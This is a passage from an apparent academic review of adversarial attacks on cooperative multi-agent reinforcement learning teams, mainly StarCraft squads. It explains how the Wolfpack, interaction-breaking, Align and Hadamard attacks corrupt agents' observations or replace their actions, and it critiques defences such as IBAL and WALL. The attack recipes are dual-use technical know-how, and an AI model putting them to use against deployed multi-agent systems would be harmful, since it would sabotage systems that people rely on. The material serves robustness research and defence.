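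By the definitions used here, Wolfpack is therefore a value-minimising attack that uses interaction structure to find its victims. The 2026 paper on the interaction-breaking attack takes a similar view, since Lee and colleagues contrast their defence with methods trained only against value-minimising attacks and include WALL among the methods they compare. Under this classification, a failure by WALL would support the broad claim that hardening teams against value-minimising attacks leaves them open to attacks on interaction. If Wolfpack were an interaction attack, the same failure would show only that training against one interaction attack does not protect a team from another. The comparison with WALL would be a demanding test of the broader claim, because WALL squads have already learned to manage when their usual helpers cannot act.

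## Hiding teammates from view and breaking joint action

Wolfpack stops teammates from helping a victim, but they can still see the victim, and the attack uses value estimates to choose its targets and their moves. The interaction-breaking attack that Lee and colleagues introduced in May 2026 instead uses estimated mutual information to choose which parts of a team to hide from each other and which of their actions to replace.

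### Two groups that cannot see each other

At the start of each episode, the attack divides the team at random into two groups, $G_1$ and $G_2$. $G_1$ has at most $K$ agents and is never more than half the team. The attack then repeats these steps:

1. It sets some of the numbers in each agent's observation to zero, choosing those that reveal most about the other group.
2. The agents choose their actions from the altered observations.
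3. With probability $P_{\text{act}}$, the attack replaces the actions of the agents in $G_1$ with the ones it estimates to carry the least information about what $G_2$ is doing.
4. The game carries out the resulting actions and pays the team its true reward.

The formal definition hides $G_2$ from $G_1$ only, but in the experiments neither group can see the other. SMAC uses zeros for allies that are dead or out of range, so every member of $G_2$ appears dead or out of range to a Marine in $G_1$.

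The attack's power depends heavily on $K$. In the tests, $P_{\text{act}}$ is $1/K$. On 8m and MMM, $K$ is 4, so a full-sized $G_1$ loses control of its actions in a quarter of the steps, an average of one replaced action per step. On 3m, $K$ is 1, and the attacker controls one Marine, a third of the squad, at every step of the battle. (Ordinary squads lost every battle on this map, so $G_1$ was evidently never empty in the tests.) Such permanent control is closer to having a traitor in the team than to EGA, which replaces only a handful of actions.

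### Scoring what an agent sees

Each agent $i$ in $G_1$ loses $L$ numbers from its observation. The attack picks the set $D^i$ with the highest total score:

$$D^{i} = \arg\max_{D:\,|D|=L}\; \sum_{d \in D}\,\sum_{j \in G_2} I\big(o^i_{d,t+1};\, a^j_t \mid a^i_t, \boldsymbol{\tau}_t\big).$$

Here $o^i_{d,t+1}$ is the $d$-th number in agent $i$'s next observation, and $a^j_t$ is teammate $j$'s latest action. The score measures how much someone who already knows the team's history and agent $i$'s own action could learn about teammate $j$'s action from that number. It applies the observation part of the influence formula discussed earlier to one number at a time.

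Zeroing a number in an observation can never add information, so any mask either helps the attacker or does nothing. Testing every mask to find the best one is impractical, because an observation on 8m has 80 numbers and there are about $6 \times 10^{22}$ ways to hide 35 of them. The attacker can instead score each number against each teammate, which takes only 4,480 scores for the whole squad, and add up those scores for any division into groups.

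To estimate the scores, Lee and colleagues use a method from Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*. For two variables $X$ and $Y$, it calculates

$$I_{\text{CLUB}}(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\big[\log p(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}\big[\log p(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term measures how well $x$ predicts the $y$ it was paired with. The second measures how well $x$ predicts a $y$ from a random other pair. If $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated, shuffling the pairs makes no difference and the result is zero.

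Cheng and colleagues prove that this quantity is never below the true mutual information, but it can be much higher. Suppose $Y$ is a bit that matches a fair bit $X$ 90% of the time. Their mutual information is 0.53 bits, but the formula gives 1.27 bits, which exceeds the maximum of 1 bit for two binary variables.

The proof also requires the true probabilities, but an attacker has only a network's approximation of them. Cheng and colleagues note that the estimate is then no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. They show that it is still one if the network's predictions fit the real pairs at least as well as the shuffled ones, and that otherwise its error is smaller than the network's prediction error. Lee and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound without stating this condition. The attack needs only the right ranking, but even a valid upper bound on every score would not guarantee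 that.

The attack's network predicts each number in the next observation as a normal distribution. A number's score is therefore roughly the square of how far the mean moves when the teammate's action changes, divided by the square of the spread. This means the ranking partly reflects how easy each number is to predict. If a teammate's action shifts two numbers' means by the same amount, but the network predicts one with a quarter of the spread, that one scores 16 times as high.

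In StarCraft, the ranking works well. Lee and colleagues show an example from 8m with one Marine in $G_1$ and seven in $G_2$, where the 35 highest-scoring numbers describe the seven teammates, five for each. But Lee and colleagues had set the budget at five per teammate to match the layout of the observation, so an attacker who knew the layout could have zeroed the same numbers without estimating anything. The scores would matter more if the layout were unknown or if teammates did not have their own entries, as in a camera image. The mask also leaves indirect evidence of teammates, since a Marine that sees an enemy losing health can infer that somebody is shooting at that enemy.

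### Why the units retreat

The action attack chooses

$$\tilde{a}^{G_1} = \arg\min_{a^{G_1}} I\big(a^{G_1};\, \hat{a}^{G_2} \mid \boldsymbol{\tau}\big),$$

where $\hat{a}^{G_2}$ contains the actions that $G_2$ has chosen from its altered observations. Taken literally, this formula has nothing to minimise over, because mutual information describes a whole distribution of actions and a single action has none. In practice, the attack tries the options of each attacked agent and takes the one with the lowest score, meaning the one that least changes a network's prediction of what $G_2$ will do. One network serves every division of the team, because it trains with the second group's actions blanked out of its input and learns to fill them in.

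The table uses invented numbers to show how this works for a Marine with three options and one neighbour. The neighbour shoots half the time overall.

| Marine's action | How often it does this | Neighbour shoots | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots | 40% | 90% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| Holds fire | 40% | 10% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| Retreats | 20% | 50% of the time | 0 bits |

The attack makes the Marine retreat because a retreat reveals nothing about the neighbour. The score does not measure harm, and holding fire scores as high as shooting even though it may harm the squad more than retreating does.

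Lee and colleagues found the same choice in real battles. On 8m, the best move for the Marines was to advance and shoot, and on MMM the best move for the Medivac was to heal badly hurt allies. The attack made both retreat consistently, whereas value-minimising attacks often sent units back and forth.

Lee and colleagues explain the retreats as a way to reduce influence on the other group. That describes the result well, but the score can't measure this influence directly. As explained earlier, an exact score would be zero for every option, so the differences probably come from events that the network's summary of the history has lost. Such events often give two Marines a shared reason to shoot but seldom one to retreat.

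The attack may also reinforce its own choice. A forced action depends only on the network's summary of the history, so it cannot reveal anything that the summary leaves out. If the network keeps training on the actions that units carry out, its training data will include more and more retreats that contain no information about the teammates, and retreating will keep scoring low. If another action had happened to score lowest early in training, it might have become the habitual choice in the same way.

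Part of the damage from a retreat is simply the loss of a unit. A Marine that walks off isn't shooting and a Medivac that flies off isn't healing, regardless of how their teammates respond.

### A lemma with a false step

The observation attack adds up separate scores, although its real target is the information that everything $G_1$ sees carries about everything $G_2$ does. Lee and colleagues justify this with a lemma. For observations $\tilde{o}$ that the attack has already masked, it states that

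$$I\big(\tilde{o}^{G_1}_{t+1};\, a^{G_2}_t \mid a^{G_1}_t, \boldsymbol{\tau}_t\big) \;\leq\; R + \sum_{i,\,j,\,d} S^{i}_{d,j}.$$

Here $S^{i}_{d,j}$ is the score of number $d$ in agent $i$'s observation against teammate $j$. The sum covers every agent in $G_1$, every teammate in $G_2$ and every number that the mask leaves visible. If $R$ is small, hiding the numbers with the highest scores keeps the total low. The proof has three steps:

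1. It splits the left side into one term for each number and teammate, and collects everything that depends on combinations in a leftover term, $R$.
2. In each term, it replaces the actions of the whole group, $a^{G_1}$, with agent $i$'s own action, $a^i$. It assumes that this can only make the term larger.
3. It drops the masked numbers, because a constant zero carries no information.

The second step is invalid because conditioning on more variables can raise mutual information, as the two-door game with the sign showed. To see how this affects the lemma, suppose agents 2 and 3 each toss a fair coin to decide whether to flip a switch. Agent 1 sees a lamp that lights when exactly one of them flips a switch, so the lamp shows the exclusive-or of two fair bits.

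| Agent 2 flips | Agent 3 flips | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Off |
| No | Yes | On |
| Yes | No | On |
| Yes | Yes | Off |

The lamp's state alone gives no information about agent 3's action, because each state occurs once with a flip by agent 3 and once without. The lamp's state and agent 2's action together determine agent 3's action exactly. Conditioning on agent 2's action therefore raises the mutual information from 0 bits to 1.

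This is enough to disprove the lemma. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are in $G_1$, agent 3 is in $G_2$, and the lamp is the only thing any agent sees. The left side is 1 bit because it conditions on agent 2's action. The sum on the right has a single term, which conditions only on agent 1's action and equals 0. With one number and one teammate there are no combinations, so $R$ is also 0 and the lemma's inequality becomes $1 \le 0$.

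The attack would give the lamp a score of zero and leave it visible. That may be reasonable, since agent 1 may not know what agent 2 has just done, and without knowing this it can't learn anything about agent 3 from the lamp. The separate scores may even be closer to what one agent can learn on its own. But contrary to the lemma, they don't limit what the group could learn by pooling its knowledge.

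Even where the lemma holds, a large leftover can make the scores misleading. If a teammate's action can be inferred only from several numbers together, each of those numbers scores zero. The opposite error is more likely in StarCraft, where an observation lists both a teammate's relative position and its distance, which can be calculated from the position. The sum of the scores counts their shared information twice, and hiding only the distance would achieve nothing.

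Lee and colleagues found that the leftover, the whole-group information minus the sum of the scores the attack actually uses, was close to zero on 3m and 3s_vs_3z. This leftover includes any error from the false step, so a value near zero would support the shortcut whether or not the proof is sound.

Two features of the measurement weaken this support, and the first is group size. The main experiments on both maps put at most one agent in $G_1$, and a one-agent group has no other members whose actions the proof could drop. The false step changes nothing for such a group, so the measurement can test that step only if it used larger groups. Lee and colleagues don't report the group sizes they used for it.

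The second concern is the estimator, a network that predicts each number in an observation independently of the rest. Its estimate for a whole observation is therefore exactly the sum of its estimates for the separate numbers. If the same kind of network produced the whole-group figure, any overlap between numbers would have disappeared by construction. This matters because position and distance overlap, so the true leftover should be clearly negative whenever a teammate's movements are uncertain.

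The measurement therefore provides little evidence about the lemma. This hardly matters on these StarCraft maps, because the mask still hides the teammates, as intended. But in a task where agents learn about one another by combining several clues, a mask based on the same scores could leave the important clues visible.

### Making agents disagree

An attacker can also make the agents' views of the world conflict while leaving every teammate visible. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) developed two such attacks in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The attacker can slightly change what deployed agents observe, but has no access to their networks, actions or rewards, or to the environment they trained in.

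Suppose two Marines always shoot whichever of two enemies has less health. The enemies' health is 0.50 and 0.52, so both Marines shoot the first. If the attacker changes each of one Marine's readings by 0.03, to 0.53 and 0.49, that Marine shoots the second enemy instead. Each Marine still follows a sensible rule, but they no longer concentrate their fire.

The first attack, called Align, needs to read the agents' observations. It begins by recording them for a while without interfering. It then trains a network $f$ to predict each agent's observation from everyone else's, by minimising the average squared error

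$$J(\mathbf{o}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert f(\mathbf{o}^{-i}) - o^i \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathbf{o}^{-i}$ contains the observations of all agents except $i$. When agents see the same things, the error is low. Once the network is trained, the attacker looks for changes that make the error as large as possible:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = \arg\max_{\boldsymbol{\delta}}\; J(\mathbf{o} + \boldsymbol{\delta}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_{i,d}| \leq \epsilon \ \text{ for every agent } i \text{ and number } d.$$

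It finds them in ten small steps along the gradient, and repeats the search every time the agents observe something new.

If two agents both see an enemy with health 0.50 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the attacker can make their views differ most by showing one agent 0.55 and the other 0.45. Uniform random noise of the same maximum size would make the two values differ by only about 0.03 on average. The search starts from the true observations, so it tends to widen small differences that already exist between the agents' views.

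Like the interaction-breaking attack, Align does not estimate harm, so it might use its budget to make agents disagree about an enemy that none of them can reach. It can also raise the error by causing $f$ to make mistakes, without making the agents' views conflict in any way that matters for their task.

The second attack, called Hadamard, doesn't read anything. It gives the agents perturbations that are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their matching entries add up to zero for every pair of agents. For three agents that each observe four numbers, it could use

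$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = \epsilon \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each agent's perturbation is a different row of a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are all orthogonal, meaning that any two rows agree in half of their entries and are opposite in the other half. Because every entry is 1 or −1, every change uses the full budget.

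With only two agents, orthogonal changes are a poor choice because exactly opposite changes would make the agents disagree about every entry. In a larger team, the changes can't all be opposites of one another. With ten agents, the average pair can disagree in at most 56% of entries, so the 50% that orthogonal changes produce is close to the limit.

### Results on 22 tasks

Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on ten versions of Level-Based Foraging, six StarCraft battles and six versions of Multi-Robot Warehouse, in which robots fetch shelves and see only the squares around them. They ran 50 episodes per setting. They compared the attacks with a white-box attack that makes each agent's best action less likely and with four kinds of random noise, reporting only the most damaging noise at each budget.

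Both attacks substantially reduced the agents' returns, though how they compared with random noise varied from task to task:

- **Level-Based Foraging.** Returns fell fastest in tasks where all agents had to collect each item together. In these tasks and in those where agents saw only part of the grid, Hadamard often matched or beat Align.
- **Multi-Robot Warehouse.** Both attacks worked well. Hadamard was slightly better when robots saw only a 3-by-3 area, and the prediction network became more useful as they saw more.
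- **StarCraft.** Align did consistent damage, even in a battle with 27 Marines. Hadamard struggled to beat random noise in three of the six battles.

Align worked against both QMIX and MAPPO teams. In StarCraft, it did more damage to QMIX than to MAPPO at larger budgets, while the two fared almost equally in foraging.

Agents under attack may still finish their task but take much longer. In the fully visible 8-by-8 foraging task, Align at its largest budget made episodes 286% longer. When agents on the same grid saw only one square around them, the increase was 12%, and on a larger grid small perturbations shortened episodes by up to 10%. The attack appears to have less effect when agents have little shared information to disagree about.

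Align needs very little data. The main experiments used 5,000 steps of recorded observations, but 1,000 steps worked about as well as 100,000. An earlier attack needed millions of samples, according to Andam and colleagues. One gradient step was nearly as effective as ten, which makes the attack fast enough for real-time use. The attacker must still get into the system and alter the agents' inputs at every step, which is harder and isn't reflected in these figures.

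Attacking fewer agents makes detection less likely, so Andam and colleagues use the prediction network to select the agents whose observations are easiest to predict from those of the others. Align generally stayed effective when it attacked at least half the team. Combining the two attacks, by using the prediction network to choose Hadamard's victims instead of picking them at random, lowered returns further by an average of 11.5% of their normal level in foraging and about 6% in both the warehouse and StarCraft.

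*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) takes a more common approach to the black-box problem, training a substitute model to imitate the target team. The attack then uses the substitute to calculate perturbations that push a chosen victim into a harmful action. It beat four other attacks across eight environments. The substitute gives the attacker an estimate of what a victim will do, which Align lacks, but the attacker must first learn how the team behaves.

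### Is disagreement the cause?

Andam and colleagues attribute the damage to conflict between the agents' views. Their experiments show that perturbations designed to conflict often do more harm than noise, but don't isolate the effect of conflict. A better test would give every agent the same pattern of positive and negative changes. These would be as large as Hadamard's and as unlike anything in training, but would leave the agents' views much more consistent. If returns fell as far, conflict would not be the reason.

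One of the random baselines comes close to this test because it drifts towards adding $\epsilon$ to every number that every agent sees, which shifts all views in the same direction. Align and Hadamard beat this baseline wherever they beat the best random attack, which gives the explanation some support. But a network may tolerate a uniform shift better than a mixture of positive and negative changes because the uniform shift is smoother.

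Hadamard often did best when agents saw little of their surroundings, which is evidence against the idea that it works by making them disagree. Their views overlap least in that setting, so they have the least to disagree about. Orthogonal perturbations also needn't contradict each other. The tenth number in one agent's observation may describe a different object from the tenth number in another's, so changing them in opposite directions may create no conflict. Some of the damage probably comes from each agent separately receiving an input that its network handles badly, as in an ordinary observation attack on all agents at once.

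That uncertainty also affects how to classify these attacks. They belong with interaction attacks because they are meant to stop agents from coordinating. If the damage turns out to come mainly from individual errors, training each agent to tolerate small changes in its input would be a sufficient defence, without teaching the team anything about working together.

### Severing influence or increasing it

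In AMI, an attack by Li and colleagues, a hostile agent misleads its teammates through its own behaviour. This approach is the opposite of the interaction-breaking attack's, because AMI depends on the other agents seeing the hostile one and reacting to it. Hiding the hostile agent from them would make AMI much weaker.

Separating Marines from their squad can serve either attack. When AMI's attacker drew some Marines off their route, the squad reached the enemy in two parts. The interaction-breaking attack makes a Marine retreat and hides it from the other group, so that group can't follow it. Without the mask, a retreating Marine might draw its teammates along and so have more influence on them. The action score would not capture this influence because it compares actions that agents choose at the same step, before any of them can react. AMI's score measures influence one step later, after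 a teammate has had time to respond.

Which attack does more harm depends on how well agents manage alone. If a Marine fights almost as well without seeing its allies, hiding them achieves little, but a hostile ally might still mislead it. If an agent can get a vital fact only from its teammates, hiding them may be enough to defeat the team. Even then, an agent that has lost a signal can still guess correctly, whereas one that trusts a corrupted signal can be wrong every time, as the two-door game showed.

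The attacks also leave different traces. The interaction-breaking attack falsifies observations and overrides actions, so a defender could in principle detect it by comparing an agent's input with its sensor readings, or its chosen action with the one it carried out. AMI's victims receive accurate observations and carry out the actions they choose, and only the hostile agent behaves abnormally.

A defence against one attack could make a team more vulnerable to the other. Squads trained under the interaction-breaking attack on MMM learned that wounded units should go to the Medivac when it retreats. That works well if an outside attacker has driven the Medivac away, but a hostile Medivac could retreat on purpose and draw wounded Marines out of the battle one after another. Lee and colleagues did not test their squads against a hostile Medivac.

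## Does robustness to value-minimising attacks carry over to interaction attacks?

Lee and colleagues argue that it mostly does not. Their argument, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, rests on four claims:

- **Difference in kind.** Value-minimising attacks push agents into bad actions, while the interaction-breaking attack cuts the dependence between agents.
- **No carry-over.** Teams trained against value-minimising attacks still fail when an attacker breaks their interaction.
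- **Cause.** These teams fail because they have lost interaction, not just because the attack is stronger.
- **Wider protection.** Teams trained to cope with lost interaction also withstand other attacks and the loss of a teammate.

The experiments show a large gap between teams trained in the two ways. The claim about what causes this gap has the weakest support, and without that claim, the gap could simply mean that light training does not prepare a team for a heavy attack.

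### Practising without teammates

Interaction-breaking adversarial learning (IBAL) trains a squad under the interaction-breaking attack, which hides two groups of teammates from each other and replaces some of the actions of one group, $G_1$. For each training episode, IBAL draws the size of $G_1$ at random between 0 and $K$, and the probability of replacing that group's actions between $1/K$ and a ceiling. QMIX then learns from the attacked episode in the usual way.

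The ceiling rises by 10% whenever the squad wins at least 80% of its battles, so the attack grows as the squad improves. A ceiling that starts at 0.25 would reach 1 after 15 increases. On the three smallest StarCraft maps, however, $K$ is 1, so the lowest probability is already 1 and the schedule has no effect. On those maps, half of the training episodes have no attack, and the attacker controls one unit throughout each of the others.

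Every squad in the main comparison started from a million steps of ordinary QMIX training, then trained for ten million steps with its own method. Training with IBAL took about 18% longer than with ordinary QMIX. WALL, which trains squads against the Wolfpack attack, took 80% longer than IBAL.

### An attack as a changed environment

A theorem justifies using an ordinary learning algorithm here. Suppose the attack consists of two fixed rules. One turns the true observations into altered ones. The other, $\nu$, turns the joint action $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ that the agents choose into the joint action $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}$ that they carry out. The attacked team then faces an ordinary Dec-POMDP with the altered observations and the transitions

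$$\tilde P(s' \mid s, \hat{\mathbf{a}}) = \sum_{\tilde{\mathbf{a}}} \nu(\tilde{\mathbf{a}} \mid s, \hat{\mathbf{a}})\, P(s' \mid s, \tilde{\mathbf{a}}).$$

Suppose an attacker makes a Marine retreat a quarter of the times it tries to shoot. This is equivalent to changing the environment so that the order to shoot causes a retreat a quarter of the time. The theorem is that every policy has the same value in the changed environment as in the original one under attack, because both values satisfy the same equation, $V(s) = \mathbb{E}[r + \gamma V(s')]$, which has only one solution.

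The published definition mistakenly uses the chosen action $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ in $P$ instead of the executed action, so a battle would continue as if the retreating Marine had fired. The last line of the proof uses the executed action, and the conclusion holds for the corrected version above.

This result weakens the claim that the two attacks are fundamentally different. It does not depend on mutual information, so it covers any fixed attack on observations and actions. Yuan and colleagues had already proved a similar result for attackers that replace a limited number of actions, and Lee and colleagues relied on that result when they introduced Wolfpack. Both attacks act as changes to the learning algorithm's environment. They may still require different skills from a team, but only experiments can show whether they do.

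The theorem also does not cover an attacker that adapts. If $V(\pi, \alpha)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under attack $\alpha$, training against a fixed attack looks for

$$\max_\pi V(\pi, \alpha), \qquad \text{while an adaptive attacker requires} \qquad \max_\pi \min_\alpha V(\pi, \alpha).$$

In the second problem, the environment changes whenever the team does. IBAL's own attack also changes somewhat during training, because its estimates of mutual information keep changing. The test attacks used new random seeds but the same method, so they don't show how an IBAL team would perform against an attacker adapted to its weaknesses.

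### How large the gap is

The main experiments used six StarCraft maps and five training runs per method. The table shows the published win rates averaged over the maps. "Gradient-trained" squads trained against small changes to one agent's observation that lower the value of its action. ROMANCE squads trained against EGA, which forces individual agents to take their lowest-scoring actions.

| Training | No attack | EGA | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One ally missing |
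|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 97% | 68% | 40% | 6% | 25% |
| Gradient-trained | 97% | 71% | 61% | 9% | 33% |
| ROMANCE | 98% | 89% | 64% | 14% | 40% |
| WALL | 98% | 92% | 92% | 14% | 38% |
| IBAL | 99% | 93% | 86% | 86% | 80% |

On the map 8m, WALL squads won 85.5% of battles under Wolfpack but only 13.5% under the interaction-breaking attack. IBAL squads won 79.0% under Wolfpack and 88.4% under the interaction-breaking attack. With one random Marine disabled, WALL squads won 25.4% of battles and IBAL squads won 87.0%.

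Value-minimising training gave some protection against the interaction-breaking attack. On 3s_vs_3z, where three Stalkers fight three Zealots, ROMANCE raised the win rate from 6.2% to 39.2%, but ROMANCE and WALL squads stayed below 20% on every other map. Protection carried over much better in the other direction. IBAL squads did slightly better against EGA than ROMANCE squads did, even though only the ROMANCE squads had trained against it.

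IBAL is not the best defence against everything. WALL beat it under Wolfpack on four maps:

| Map | WALL | IBAL |
|---|---|---|
| 3m | 83.3% | 70.1% |
| 2s3z | 92.7% | 83.4% |
| 8m | 85.5% | 79.0% |
| MMM | 95.6% | 84.4% |

Lee and colleagues repeated the test on Level-Based Foraging, with MAPPO in place of QMIX, and on SMACv2, a newer StarCraft benchmark that randomises unit types and starting positions. This table shows the agents' success under the interaction-breaking attack, with unattacked results in brackets.

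| Task | Ordinary training | Best other defence | IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 5 agents | 48% (80%) | 57% | 70% (83%) |
| Foraging, 10 agents | 56% (97%) | 76% | 95% (96%) |
| Foraging, 15 agents | 54% (96%) | 67% | 96% (99%) |
| MAPPO, 3s_vs_3z | 4.7% (98.0%) | 17.2% | 97.4% (98.5%) |
| MAPPO, 2s3z | 11.3% (97.9%) | 45.3% | 95.3% (100%) |
| MAPPO, 8m | 4.7% (98.5%) | 25.0% | 95.0% (98.3%) |
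| SMACv2, Terran | 10.9% (60.9%) | 26.6% | 48.8% (78.1%) |
| SMACv2, Zerg | 11.3% (45.3%) | 26.5% | 33.1% (51.6%) |
| SMACv2, Protoss | 5.4% (54.7%) | 21.9% | 50.4% (77.2%) |

QMIX's restricted value estimates do not explain the gap, because MAPPO has no such restriction and its squads collapsed in the same way. The other defences in these extra tests trained against random disturbances or attacks on observations. The extra tests did not include ROMANCE or WALL, so the evidence about squads hardened against value-minimising action attacks comes only from the six original StarCraft maps with QMIX.

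The comparison also leaves out defences against reward corruption and false messages. The squads send no messages for a filter to check, and reward corruption would have required an attack during training. The experiments therefore show a gap only for squads hardened against certain attacks on observations and actions, and the result may not extend to robust methods in general.

### Lost teamwork or a heavier attack?

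The attacks in these tests had very different budgets. The published settings omit the limits for EGA and Wolfpack. Lee and colleagues probably used the same limits when they introduced Wolfpack, because ordinary squads' average win rates are almost the same in both sets of results. Assuming they did, the following table shows what each attack could do in a 30-step battle on 8m.

| Attack | Actions replaced | Observations changed |
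|---|---|---|
| Random | About 9 | Noise on one agent at each step |
| Gradient | None | Each number shifts by 0.1, for one agent at each step |
| EGA | Up to 4 | None |
| Wolfpack | Up to 10 | None |
| Interaction-breaking, full-sized group | About 30 | Every agent loses sight of the other group at every step |

On the smallest maps, where the attacker controls one unit throughout, the interaction-breaking attack comes close to removing that unit from the team. To check how close, this table compares published win rates under the attack with those when one ally is disabled.

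| Map | Ordinary, attacked | Ordinary, ally missing | WALL, attacked | WALL, ally missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 6.2% | 5.2% | 26.2% | 37.5% |
| 2s3z | 3.1% | 0.0% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 8m | 7.3% | 13.3% | 13.5% | 25.4% |
| 1c3s5z | 18.8% | 80.8% | 18.8% | 80.2% |
| MMM | 0.0% | 51.0% | 13.5% | 77.1% |

On the first three maps, the attack did about as much damage as disabling a unit, and on 8m it did only somewhat more. Hiding teammates and choosing actions by mutual information may therefore have added little on these maps, and an attacker who only disabled one Marine might have produced nearly the same gap.

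On the maps with the two largest squads, however, MMM and 1c3s5z (one Colossus, three Stalkers and five Zealots a side), the attack did far more harm than losing one unit. It was even worse than losing two, since WALL squads with two allies missing still won 50.0% on 1c3s5z and 27.1% on MMM. Lost firepower alone can't explain these results.

The cause of the collapse could be lost interaction, as Lee and colleagues believe, or unfamiliar input. A network that has never seen half of its teammates vanish at once may make poor choices even about enemies it can see. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that QMIX and MAPPO squads won almost every battle against the opponent they had trained against, but failed badly when only the opponent's strategy changed. A collapse under attack is therefore not enough to show that broken interaction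 caused it.

Attack strength could also explain why protection carries over much better in one direction. A squad trained under heavy disruption should cope easily with lighter disruption of any kind. WALL squads' success against EGA and ROMANCE squads' weakness against Wolfpack fit this explanation, since Wolfpack is the stronger attack.

But strength cannot be the whole explanation, because then IBAL squads should also have beaten WALL squads under Wolfpack. They did worse on four maps, which suggests that withstanding Wolfpack takes a skill that squads don't learn from IBAL, perhaps protecting a victim whose usual helpers cannot act. So the kind of attack matters to some extent, even though the theorem applies to all fixed attacks alike.

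Better controls could separate these explanations. One would force the lowest-scoring actions on the same agents at the same steps as the interaction-breaking attack, so that both attacks had the same budget. Another would hide the same number of observation entries, chosen at random. If WALL squads survived both controls but still failed under the interaction-breaking attack, lost interaction would be a much more convincing cause. Testing trained squads against the hiding and the replaced actions separately would also help, because Lee and colleagues separated them only when training IBAL.

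### How much IBAL had practised for its tests

IBAL squads faced the interaction-breaking attack in both training and testing, so their 86% average is weak evidence of wider protection. WALL squads' 92% average was also against the attack they had trained on. Tests against attacks that IBAL squads had not trained on are fairer evidence.

IBAL's results against EGA and Wolfpack are strong evidence of this kind. The missing-ally results are less independent than they look, because IBAL squads on the small maps spent half their training with one unit under hostile control. That unit usually walked away from the fight, and the others had to manage without it. None of the other methods trained with a unit out of action for whole battles. An obvious comparison would be a squad trained with randomly disabled units, which might do as well without estimating mutual information.

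The results on 3m suggest that IBAL squads may also learn how this particular attacker behaves. They won 78.3% of battles when the attack controlled one of their three Marines but only 25.0% when one Marine was disabled. The other two Marines had to do most of the fighting in both cases. But a disabled Marine stands still, while a retreating one may draw enemies away or survive longer, and a squad could learn to use that.

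Tuning may also have helped IBAL. Lee and colleagues chose the group size and the number of hidden entries partly from missing-ally tests on 2s3z and 8m, then reported missing-ally results on the same maps. Tuning alone is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 87.0% versus 25.4%, but the figures may overstate IBAL's advantage.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues is relevant to which part of the training matters. They kept the attack on actions, but instead of setting the selected observation entries to zero, they added random noise to them in one version and made small harmful changes along the gradient in another.

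| Map | Zeros (IBAL) | Random noise | Gradient changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 88.4% | 78.1% | 38.5% |
| MMM | 88.7% | 71.9% | 77.6% |

They describe this as a test with one ally missing. But IBAL's figures match its results under the interaction-breaking attack, not its missing-ally results of 87.0% and 92.7%, so the description is probably wrong. If these are interaction-attack results, squads that practised with noise did far better on both maps than WALL's 13.5%. Unless the noise was strong enough to hide teammates, most of IBAL's advantage did not require practising with hidden teammates, and probably came from practising with replaced actions.

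The attack on observations still seems to contribute something. In a separate test on 8m with one ally missing, performance dropped substantially when either half of the attack was left out of training. Hiding random entries instead of the highest-scoring ones caused a smaller drop. These results support training with both kinds of disruption, but give weaker support for using mutual information to choose which entries to hide.

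### Does robustness transfer between other disturbances?

In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Li, Mao and colleagues provide independent evidence from a much larger set of experiments, 82,620 in total. They trained teams to control robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and power-grid voltage, using three common CTDE methods. They then changed one training setting at a time, such as the learning rate or the type of network, and tested the resulting teams under 13 disturbances: six to observations, six to actions, and one to physical properties of the environment. The disturbances to observations and actions affected either the whole team slightly or one agent more strongly.

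Li and colleagues asked whether teams that withstood one disturbance also tended to withstand another. The correlation was significantly lower between disturbances of different types than between disturbances of the same type, and also when one disturbance affected a single agent and the other affected all agents. They call the types "uncorrelated", which is too strong, since their tests show that some correlations are lower than others, not that they are zero.

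This makes it unsurprising that WALL squads failed. WALL trains a squad against replaced actions, but the interaction-breaking attack also hides numbers in the agents' observations. Replacing actions affects a few agents, while hiding numbers affects all of them. Either difference could make a squad fail, even if the hidden numbers had nothing to do with teammates. The study therefore supports the claim that robustness carries over poorly, but it also offers another explanation for this.

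Its evidence is indirect, though, because most of the teams had ordinary training with different settings. A low correlation among these teams does not show what adversarial training would do. A defence might transfer well between two disturbances even if ordinary teams' robustness to one is unrelated to their robustness to the other. Also, none of the 13 disturbances was designed to hide teammates or break up joint action.

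The study also found that choosing the best settings for each task improved robustness by about 35% on average, without any adversarial training. When Li and colleagues applied settings chosen this way to ERNIE, one of the defences compared with IBAL, its robustness improved by about 66%. Comparisons between defences can therefore be misleading if developers tuned some more carefully than others.

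### Penalising dependence directly

IBAL trains agents to cope when teammates disappear. Another approach discourages agents from relying so heavily on what they observe in the first place. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) introduces a method called MIR3 that uses no attacker during training. Agents instead maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(r_t - \lambda\, I(\mathbf{h}_t; \mathbf{a}_t)\big)\right],$$

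where $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the team's joint history and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The mutual information is low when the agents act in much the same way whatever they have seen. The method's main theorem states that this objective is a lower bound on a combined measure of unattacked performance and average performance when the worst possible attacker controls some of the agents.

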